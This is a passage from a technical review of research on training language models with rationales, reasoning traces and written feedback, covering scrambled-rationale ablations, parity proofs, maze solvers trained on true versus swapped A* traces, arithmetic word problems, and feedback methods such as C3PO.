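Rationale-after training did best for every student on every question set. It beat training on bare labels by an average of 8.3 points across the nine combinations of student and question set. The student answers before writing any reasons, so none of this gain comes from reasoning at test time.

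Scrambling the words after the label lowered the score by only 1.2 points on average, so about six-sevenths of the gain remained. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't matter after the label. But scrambling lowered the score in all nine combinations, so their figures support the slightly weaker claim that coherence matters little there.

Students trained with scrambled text before the label did very badly. On QuaRel, where guessing would give 50 percent, they scored between 20.5 and 45.3 percent. They must often have failed to give a usable answer at all, so their scores are a poor measure of what they had learned about the questions. Wadhwa and colleagues also replaced 10 to 90 percent of each rationale's tokens with a blank marker. When heavily masked text came before the label, the students often wrote blank markers until they reached the length limit instead of answering.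 At 60 percent masking, they did worse than students trained on bare labels. When the masked text came after the label, some gain remained until more than 60 percent of the tokens were blank, and accuracy then fell back to the bare-label level.

To find which part of a rationale is needed, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to an output. It gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up each token's influence on the label along the way. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens from rationales that averaged 36. For the baseball question, these included "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". With only such tokens after the label, GPT-2 scored 71.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, or 71.2 percent if they were in random order, slightly above its score with full rationales.

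Other word lists did worse. Paid annotators chose up to 15 important words from each of about 2,000 QuaRel rationales. GPT-2 trained on those words scored 67.1 percent on QuaRel, compared with 59.1 when trained on bare labels and 71.0 on full rationales. Training on fifteen words similar in meaning to the correct answer barely helped, giving 63.8 percent on CommonsenseQA. So adding words after the label isn't enough, even when they relate to the answer. The useful words seem to connect the answer to the question. The method that produced the better list saves no work, however, because it requires complete rationales and a model already trained on them.

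Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless filler tokens before GPT-2's label to test how much extra computation could help on its own. Accuracy improved with up to about 11 tokens, then leveled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy achieved with real rationales.

These results fit the idea that features learned for predicting a rationale also help with predicting the label. Scrambling a rationale keeps the words relevant to the example, so learning to predict "strength" and "throw" could still build such features. The idea would also explain why using rationales from other examples hurt BART-large's performance in Ross and colleagues' experiment, since swapping rationales replaces those words.

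Small training sets may be why rationale-after training helped here but hurt in Shi and colleagues' experiments. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, and QuaRel has 2,740 questions in total.

All of these scores are for held-out questions from the same datasets. A student that had only learned to associate "bodybuilder" with "faster" would get the baseball question right but a question about running a marathon wrong. The tests don't include questions like the marathon one, so they can't show whether the student learns a better rule from a handful of content words or a stronger word association.

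### Explanations in larger students

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested a larger student, Mistral-7B, on datasets it had not been trained on. The student rated conversations on a five-point scale for qualities such as how natural a reply sounds. Three other models supplied the training ratings and explanations. For naturalness, the researchers trained a student on each of six conversation datasets and tested it on the other five. Adding explanations reduced the error in 27 of the 30 comparisons. Training on film dialogue with explanations, rather than without, reduced the mean squared error on questions about Amazon products from 0.0385 to 0.0162.

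They also replaced the explanations with words drawn at random from other explanations for the same rating. About three-tenths of the improvement remained, averaged over the six datasets. Random dictionary words helped very little. As with the smaller students, most of the gain came from words specific to the example. But the teachers supplied the ratings counted as correct in all six datasets, so a lower error means closer agreement with them. If the teachers tended to rate long replies as natural, a student could learn that cue and still do well on every dataset.

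In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) used the answer-masking control that has been missing so far. They trained ten models of 4 to 70 billion parameters to justify known answers to about 3,500 mathematics problems, and left the answer tokens out of the loss. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, covering graduate-level science, general knowledge and logical puzzles, the trained models beat the original models' direct answers in 25 of 30 comparisons.

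Most of that improvement came from the prompt. Before this training, asking a model to answer first and then justify its answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and training added only 0.4. Sin and colleagues did not train any models on the answers alone, so even the 0.4 points may come from practice on mathematics. Results also depended on who wrote the justifications. Training one model on a stronger model's justifications lowered its science score from 40.2 to 36.4 percent, while training it on its own raised the score to 45.2 percent.

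A student that is already good at a task may get worse at it after distillation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' rationales for mathematics problems. In most cases, the students did worse on mathematics benchmarks than before. The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers did far better than the students. Distillation consistently helped on 10 or 11 of these, depending on the teachers. Earlier studies had missed the decline because they only compared distilled students with each other.

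### Long reasoning before the answer

Since 2025, much of the work on distillation has used long traces, in which the teacher tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. The student learns to write a similar trace before each answer, so the finding that order hardly matters may not apply.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 4,618 traces. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 66.3 percent. Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer still raised accuracy to 63.1 percent, and training on traces with 70 percent of their digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0 percent. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, leaving accuracy at 56.1 percent.

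Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does, because replacing *all* the digits reduced accuracy to 2.7 percent. Training apparently still works despite many local errors, as long as the student can learn how one step leads to another. Experiments with maze solvers take the point further by pairing each problem with a trace from a different problem.

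Training on truncated reasoning can also be worse than training on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student model trained to carry out tasks on websites. It completed 41.5 percent of them after training with full reasoning and 33.6 percent after training with none. When the researchers cut off each block of reasoning at 500 characters, the student completed 31.0 percent, and at 250 characters it completed 26.8 percent. It may have learned to stop reasoning too early.

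A reasoning trace doesn't have to be complete. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports better average results from keeping only the beginning and end of each trace than from keeping all of it. The style of the reasoning can also matter a lot. In *TraceForge* (2026), student models trained on identical answers scored about 60 percent on two programming tests with one version of the reasoning text and below 7 percent with another.

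### Tests on other kinds of task

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared training on long reasoning with training on ordinary answers. They used the same teacher and questions, and switched the teacher's reasoning mode on or off. This controls for the teacher's quality, although an ordinary answer can contain more than a bare label. For students trained only on mathematics, the table shows the change in percentage points when the training data included reasoning.

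| Test | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |

Training on mathematical reasoning hurt small student models on general tasks and helped larger ones only on multiple-choice questions. Training on reasoning about a broad mix of questions worked much better, raising scores on open-ended general tasks by 8 to 24 points at every model size. All these students wrote out their reasoning during the test, so the gains reflect both what they learned and the extra computation.

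For *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student to rank tables by how well they answer a question. Training on full reasoning traces beat training on answers alone on all four in-distribution benchmarks, but did worse on three of the four out-of-distribution ones. On those three, the student trained on traces produced an unreadable ranking for 8 to 15 percent of the questions, and each of these scored zero. Counting only its readable rankings would raise its scores from between 83 and 90 to between 96 and 99, above the 88 to 92 of the student trained on answers. This correction is probably too generous, because the unreadable cases may have been the harder questions. Still, the student trained on traces may have scored lower mainly because it sometimes failed to finish its output, rather than because it had learned a worse rule for ranking tables.

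A third student received the trace as part of its input and was scored only on the ranking. It averaged 90.5 on the out-of-distribution benchmarks, compared with 87.5 for the student trained on full traces and 85.0 for the one trained on answers alone. The traces usually ended with the correct ranking, so the third student could have copied it during training. It still did well when it had to write its own reasoning. Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in exploratory tests on mathematics.

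Some out-of-distribution evidence also suggests that the words specific to a case matter most. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a small sample of questions paired with the wrong responses. Stock phrases such as "based on the user's request" became easier to predict, while words specific to the question became harder. The researchers used this difference to identify the specific words, then gave them more weight when training 8-billion-parameter students to use software tools. On one unfamiliar benchmark, accuracy rose from 14.0 to 27.8 percent for one student and from 19.5 to 32.0 percent for the other. On another, the gains were about 4 to 5 points. The training included reasons both with and without the extra weight, so the comparison shows which parts of a rationale are worth learning,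 but not whether a student would have transferred better without any rationale.

Training conditions can also affect how well reasoning generalizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that performance outside mathematics may fall early in training and recover later, so a short run can make training on reasoning look harmful. Stronger models learn procedures that carry over to other subjects, while weaker ones mostly copy the length of the traces. A low training loss is not a reliable sign of transfer either. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), the traces that students learned to predict best led to worse generalization than another teacher's traces.

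As of October 2026, whether training on traces teaches reasoning or only its surface form is still a central question in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). A fairly simple experiment is still missing for rationales placed after the answer. It would train larger students on bare labels, real rationales or scrambled rationales, then test them on questions where the cues in the training data point to the wrong answer.

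## Maze solvers trained on true and false reasoning steps

A program can check every reasoning step in some artificial puzzles, but not in ordinary-language rationales. Researchers can therefore use these puzzles to train one model on true steps and another on false ones while keeping the answers the same. For one such puzzle, there is also a proof that true steps help.

### Parity, a puzzle that needs its steps

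Suppose each input is a row of 20 bits, and the label is whether an even or odd number of 6 hidden bits are on. The learner has to find the right 6 among 38,760 possible sets. No single bit predicts the label, and even a rule that uses five of the six hidden bits does no better than guessing, because the remaining bit is as likely to make the total even as odd.

The labels do contain enough information to identify the hidden set of bits. A wrong set gives the right label on half of all inputs, so after 26 random examples there is less than one chance in a thousand that any wrong set still fits. A program could find the hidden set by trying every set. But a neural network learns by small adjustments, which requires partly right rules to score better than wrong ones, and in this problem, called parity, they score no better.

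Suppose the hidden bits are 2, 5, 9, 12, 16 and 19, and that 2, 5 and 12 are on. A rationale could say whether the running count is even or odd as each bit is added, starting with the second: even, even, odd, odd, odd. The last result is the label. The first result combines two bits, and each later one combines the previous result with a new bit. The learner chooses from pairs of values it already has, with 190 pairs to consider at the first step and 276 at the last, or 1,160 in all. At every step, the right pair predicts the result perfectly and the other pairs don't predict it at all.

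Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple recurrent network can learn parity from true partial results, with the number of updates growing only polynomially with input length. Their proof extends to any task solvable in polynomial time, if the training data break it into steps that each depend on a few earlier results. Without the steps, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these tasks, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

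Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. When a network trains on answers alone, its updates hardly depend on which bits are hidden, so a little noise obscures the useful part. In their experiment with 64-bit inputs and 32 hidden bits, a network trained on answers alone never did better than guessing, while one that received the true earlier results at each step solved the problem. A third network had to build on its own earlier results during training. Its partial results improved, but its final answers stayed at chance because the last step is useless until every earlier step is right.

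The advantage grows with the length of the input. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), estimates of the number of examples needed to learn a parity of k bits out of d range from about d^(k/2) to d^(k−1). With six hidden bits, doubling the input length would multiply that number by 8 to 32. For a step that combines one known result with one new bit, the number would roughly double.

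Reasoning steps can be useful for training even when some are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) analyzes parity when each partial result may be flipped and the error carries forward. With five steps and a 5 percent chance of a flip at each, about 20 percent of the final labels are wrong. Each step still follows correctly from the previous one 95 percent of the time, so the steps are much less noisy than the labels. This may be why Li and colleagues' students could learn from mathematical traces with many wrong digits.

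Steps copied from a different input, by contrast, would match the true partial results only half the time, by chance, and would carry no information about the label. This is close to the case in which, according to Altabaa and colleagues, reasoning text gives no statistical advantage.

### Turning a search into training text

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this kind of copying in *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026). The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning steps came from A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

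For each cell it reaches, A* records the number of steps from the start, g, and an estimate of the steps remaining, h. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm keeps a list of open cells. It repeatedly closes the one with the lowest g + h and adds that cell's free neighbors to the list, until it closes the goal. Take a 3-by-3 grid with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0):

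| Cell closed | g + h | Cells added to the open list |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 + 2 | (0,1) with 1 + 3 |
| (0,1) | 1 + 3 | (0,2) with 2 + 4, (1,1) with 2 + 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 + 2 | (1,2) with 3 + 3, (2,1) with 3 + 1 |
| (2,1) | 3 + 1 | (2,2) with 4 + 2, (2,0) with 4 + 0 |
| (2,0) | 4 + 0 | None, because this is the goal |

The search never closes the three cells in the far row, which all have a sum of 6. In the training text, each operation is a short line. For example, "create 1 1 c2 c2" adds cell (1,1) to the open list and "close 1 1 c2 c2" closes it. The full trace comes before the path, so this is rationale-first training.

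The researchers took the design of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained models with this design from random weights on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from each maze's own search trace. Others learned from swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the search trace of a different maze. A third group learned only from the paths.

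A program checks each trace a model writes by replaying it. It rejects the trace if, for instance, the model opens a wall cell, closes a cell that was never open, or ends with a path other than the one its search found. The path itself counts as correct if it reaches the goal and every move is legal, even if it isn't the shortest.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues used five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops. Kruskal mazes have many short dead ends, and depth-first mazes have long corridors. The other two kinds, which can have loops, are caves dug by a random walk and grids with walls scattered at random over 30 to 50 percent of their area. They trained one set of models on Wilson mazes and another on random-wall mazes.

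The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful outputs more likely. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes solved. For models trained on true traces, the figure in brackets is the percentage of correct solutions that came with a valid trace, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
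|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Wilson mazes* | | | | | |
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| True traces | 79.9 (98) | 83.2 (97) | 54.0 (92) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| True, then reinforcement | 89.6 (98) | 91.7 (98) | 62.4 (93) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped, then reinforcement | 99.5 | 99.3 | 81.9 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| *On random-wall mazes* | | | | | |
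| True traces | 40.8 (89) | 44.6 (93) | 19.9 (85) | 62.1 (85) | 56.2 (81) |
| Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| True, then reinforcement | 63.7 (52) | 68.8 (50) | 27.9 (51) | 91.2 (46) | 89.1 (43) |
| Swapped, then reinforcement | 69.0 | 75.5 | 41.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They still did about as well as the others on Wilson mazes, and much better when the training mazes had random walls. The random-wall advantage remained when the researchers retrained both models from different starting weights. After retraining, the swapped-trace model solved 87.8 percent of the cave mazes and the true-trace model solved 66.3 percent.

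Valmeekam and colleagues say that the swapped models generalize better, but the evidence is uneven. Among the models trained on Wilson mazes, the swapped one was slightly worse on depth-first mazes, and its only clear advantage on an unfamiliar kind was on caves, where it scored 11.7 percent against zero. Among those trained on random walls, the swapped model was better on every kind of maze, by 33 points on the familiar mazes, by about as much on caves, and by only 5 to 9 points on the three kinds without loops. That looks more like a model that is better at solving mazes in general than one that is especially good at transfer.

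Training on true traces also didn't teach an A* procedure that carried over to longer searches. Another model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 percent of new mazes in that range, but only 16.2 percent of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Barely half of these correct solutions had a valid trace.

### What the swapped traces can prove

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that what intermediate tokens mean to a reader is not why they help. The results from the swapped models show that a model can solve these mazes without writing a true account of its search, but not that a model trained on true traces makes no use of them. One model can reach 80 percent by following its trace, and another can reach it while ignoring its trace.

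One way to test whether the path depends on the trace would be to change a step in the middle of the trace and see whether the path changes. Without that test, the evidence is mixed. For the model trained on true Wilson traces, 92 to 98 percent of correct solutions on mazes without loops had a valid trace. This is a strong association, although the researchers treat anything below 100 percent as a failure of the link. But in 8 percent of its responses, the model searched without error and then gave a different path from the one it had found.

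Reinforcement learning helped the model trained on random walls solve many more mazes, but the share of the model's correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81–93 percent to 43–52 percent. This is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the path and not the steps.

True traces may also have a practical disadvantage. Across the five test sets, the true-trace model trained on random walls wrote a malformed trace 31 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the swapped model. Some models kept writing until they reached the length limit and never gave a path. If most malformed traces ended without a correct path, they could account for the whole 17-point difference in average accuracy. Singh and colleagues' table-ranking model had a similar problem with unreadable output. Mistakes in a trace also hurt a model that relies on it, but not one that has learned to ignore it.

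Results from mixed training data fit this account. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when some traces were swapped and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than truth. However, a model trained on mixed data can't safely rely on its trace or ignore it. That would explain the drop in accuracy, and the truth of the steps could still matter when all of them are true.

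### Why a trace from the wrong maze might help

Models trained on Wilson mazes did far better with either kind of trace than with solutions alone. The swapped traces must have helped in some way other than by giving information about the maze being solved.

One possible explanation is the extra computation from writing thousands of tokens before the path. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that adding a row of slashes to the input can raise pretrained models' scores on mathematics problems. Training a maze model on filler tokens as long as the A* traces would test this explanation, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not do so.

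The swapped traces also contain true information about mazes in general, because each is a correct search of some grid. To predict a trace's tokens, a model has to learn which coordinates are neighbors and how the distance to the goal changes from one cell to the next. It has to learn the same things to write a legal path, but a path contains far fewer tokens than a search, so training on solutions alone gives it much less practice. If this extra practice is the main benefit of the swapped traces, traces of the same length from a different kind of puzzle should help much less.

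Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like text added to the prompt that makes the model more likely to solve the task, even if the text makes no sense to a person. This may well describe reinforcement learning, which favors traces that lead to correct answers. But it explains the first stage of training poorly, because the researchers assigned the swapped traces at random, so the model couldn't learn which ones were helpful.

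### The same test on a pretrained model

A model that starts from random weights knows nothing about grids, so it can learn a lot even from the wrong maze's trace. A pretrained model already knows about coordinates and distances. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written as English sentences. These are the percentages solved:

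| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| True traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, pointing out that training on swapped traces greatly improves on the original model. But training on bare solutions does too, and it did better than swapped traces on four of the five kinds of maze. True traces beat swapped ones on all five. Compared with bare solutions, true traces raised accuracy by 21 points on depth-first mazes, which the model had not trained on, but lowered it by 8 points on caves.

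This is a single experiment, and the researchers warn that Qwen may have been trained on mazes before. Even so, the benefit of swapped traces disappeared in the one pretrained model they tested, and the benefit of true traces appeared mainly on unfamiliar mazes. Training on solutions alone gave a near-perfect score on Wilson mazes, so testing only on those would have hidden the benefit of true traces.

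The steps in this experiment are written in English, but they only record what a search did. For example, "Closing Node with coordinates (8,8)" gives no reason why that was a good move. The maze results are therefore more relevant to long mathematical traces than to explanations of why a label is right or a behavior is desirable.

### The argument against reading traces as thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), the same group that ran the maze study, urge researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They argue that the habit has little evidence behind it, gives people false confidence in answers, and misdirects research. For example, a model trained on complex mazes failed on most grids with no obstacles between start and goal, and often wrote extremely long traces for them, which undercuts the common practice of taking a long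 trace as a sign of hard thinking.

The paper adds evidence from question-answering experiments by the same group, in which pretrained models fine-tuned on incorrect steps and correct answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct steps. In a separate study, human participants found the traces that produced the most accurate student models the hardest to follow. Another study found that showing people a trace made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

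These findings are good reasons to be careful about trusting an answer because its trace looks sensible. But the paper overreaches on the separate question of whether true steps make better training data. Kambhampati and colleagues write that no theory connects the meaning of intermediate tokens to the final solution, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The parity proofs are such a theory, because they show that a network can learn from true steps a task that it can't feasibly learn from answers alone. They rule out the general claim, though they don't show that a large model's English text has the same role.

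They state a milder position, that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people understand but don't need one. *Shape of Thought* (2025) supports this, finding that pretrained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters can learn more from flawed traces than from correct ones written by people. But unlike a trace from another problem, a flawed attempt at the right problem can still contain many useful steps.

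### Arithmetic gives the opposite result

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026), which shares two authors with the maze study, reached a different result on swapped traces. The study trained 124-million-parameter models from random weights on artificial word problems. In one problem, each manatee has a given number of ilea, each salt marsh has three more manatees than that number, and the model must find how many organs a marsh contains. To do so, it has to work out five quantities in order, and a program can check each one. All numbers wrap around after 22. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time.

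The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last two columns cover out-of-distribution problems.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
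| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Here, training on swapped traces gave worse results than training without traces. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, presumably because it could work those out without written steps. It solved only 30 percent of problems with eleven operations. On the longest problems it did barely better than always answering zero, while the model trained on true traces still solved 58 percent. Evidently, the extra tokens alone didn't provide the computation these problems needed.

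Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what makes a test unfamiliar. A new kind of maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer arithmetic problem needs more operations in sequence. The form of the answer may matter too. A maze path is a series of moves, and each can build on the one before. An arithmetic answer is one number, so the model has to write all the intermediate results in the trace or keep them inside the network. In this respect, arithmetic problems are much more like parity than mazes are.

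Their results also show that a useful trace can fail a strict check. When the first 10 percent of sentences were scrambled, no trace passed, but accuracy matched that of the model trained on true traces. Most of each trace was still readable, and the scrambled part kept its names and numbers. Even the model trained on true traces wrote invalid traces for 31.6 percent of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations. About half of these invalid traces used a wrong quantity at some step. In most of those cases, the quantity happened to have the right value or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The checker correctly rejected these traces, but many still contained a working calculation.

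## Learning from written feedback and from critiques

A reasoning trace leads from a question to its answer, while feedback and critiques start from a flawed answer, often one that the model in training wrote. Write x for the question, as before, y₀ for the flawed answer, c for the comment on it and y₁ for a corrected answer. A trainer can use the comment in three ways, each with its own loss:

- Someone uses the comment to write a corrected answer, and the model trains on that answer without seeing the comment: −log p(y₁|x)
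- The model learns to write the comment: −log p(c|x,y₀)
- The model reads the comment while it learns to write the corrected answer: −log p(y₁|x,y₀,c)

The first loss trains the model to answer from the question alone, which is normally all it gets at test time. The second doesn't train it to answer, and the third trains it to answer with help that it won't normally have at test time.

As with rationales, a score may improve because the comments' writer is more knowledgeable, or because the comments give the answer away. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes a bare verdict, a verdict with the correct answer, and a step-by-step assessment, which is the only one of the three that explains anything. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a control in which every comment is the same general instruction to recheck the reasoning, and a filter that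 removes comments containing the correct answer.

### Turning feedback into corrected answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call the first use imitation learning from language feedback. They applied it to summaries of Reddit posts:

1. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarizes a post.
2. A paid annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
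3. The same model reads the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes five new summaries.
4. The researchers ask the model, in five different wordings, whether each new summary incorporates the feedback. They keep the one with the highest average probability of "yes".
5. They fine-tune the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to write that summary from the post alone.

For each of 5,000 posts, the annotator also wrote an ideal summary and chose between two others written by the model, so three kinds of human input could be compared. Evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 new posts. The table shows how often they preferred each method's summary to one written by a person.

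| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on corrected summaries | 31.3% |
| The same, choosing the best of 64 with a model of human preferences | 50.8% |

Corrected summaries beat human ones as training data by 2.4 points. This margin is small, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7, but the order was the same with 100 and 1,000 posts. The human summaries were generally better, but the corrected ones were easier for GPT-3 to predict, which may have made them easier to imitate. A similar effect may explain why one model in Sin and colleagues' study learned more from its own justifications than from a stronger model's.

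Preference comparisons helped more than written feedback. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the annotators' choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model. This method beat every model that had only been fine-tuned, though it required generating 64 summaries for each post. Combining this method with feedback gave the 50.8 percent in the last row, which comes from a separate evaluation.

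People wrote the feedback here, so its effect can't come from a stronger model. But evaluators preferred the model's second summary to its first 59.4 percent of the time when the model only had instructions to improve the first, and 63.9 percent of the time when it also had feedback. Since 50 percent would mean no improvement, about two-thirds of the gain came from trying again. Choosing the best of five attempts with feedback raised the figure to 69.1 percent. Feedback also made the model more likely to fix the annotator's main complaint, which single attempts addressed 49.6 percent of the time with feedback and 30.8 percent without. The comparison of fine-tuned models doesn't include one trained on second attempts made without feedback, so it doesn't isolate what the comments contributed to the final result.

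An earlier paper by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 comments. In the larger study, a model trained on 100 comments did worse than the instruction-following model. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the comments explain the difference. The researchers wrote the first set themselves and often specified what the new summary should include, and such comments are closer to demonstrations than to explanations. The crowd workers' comments in the larger study varied more.

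### Feedback applied where it does not belong

Feedback can also concern a model's behavior in general, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A user who gives this instruction presumably still wants emojis in messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that models often apply such feedback too broadly.

Their remedy has the unwieldy name Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, or C3PO. GPT-4 first turns the feedback into two sets of prompts. For feedback asking for code alone in answer to Python coding questions, one set contains requests for Python code. The other contains similar-looking questions, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set contains unrelated prompts from an existing collection. The model in training, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answers them all and revises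 its answers to the first set in line with the feedback. Training then combines three losses:

loss = preference for revised over original answers + λ₁ × (loss on original answers to unrelated prompts) + λ₂ × (loss on original answers to similar-looking prompts)

The last two terms teach the model to leave its behavior alone where the feedback doesn't apply. The researchers tested this on 100 pieces of feedback. In the table, a higher score in the first column means the model follows the feedback more where it should. The second column measures how much its behavior changed where it shouldn't have, so zero is ideal.

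| Method | Change where feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training on revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

This is a case of two rules fitting the same labels. If every training example is an email to the boss, "never use emojis" fits as well as the intended rule, "don't use emojis in emails to the boss." The comment distinguishes the two rules, but training on the revised answers leaves it out. The model overgeneralized even when the prompt included the comment and an instruction to apply it only where relevant. C3PO teaches the comment's limits with examples where it applies and examples where it doesn't, so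 the explanation affects the model through better-chosen demonstrations.

GPT-4's knowledge went into those examples, but the other fine-tuned models used the same revised answers, so that knowledge can't explain C3PO's advantage over them. The test prompts came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training prompts, and a user's real boundary cases may be less clear-cut.

### Feedback in reinforcement learning

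More recent methods use written feedback during reinforcement learning. The usual reward for an attempt is a single number, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same question. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A written comment could still explain why each one failed.

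Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with comments from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one version, Llama makes an attempt, reads Qwen's comment and tries again. Training then makes Llama more likely to give a good second attempt as its first answer.

The effect of training on second attempts depends on the average they are compared with. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight second attempts are right. If the second attempts are compared with their own average, each scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the model doesn't change. Song and colleagues compare them with the average of the first attempts instead, so each scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

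Their other version makes Llama predict the comment on its first attempt as well as learn from the reward. The table compares both versions with training on rewards alone. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 10, and the others are percentages of correct answers. In every test, the model answers once, without feedback.

| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, with feedback and a retry | Second attempt as target | Also predicting the comment |
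|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

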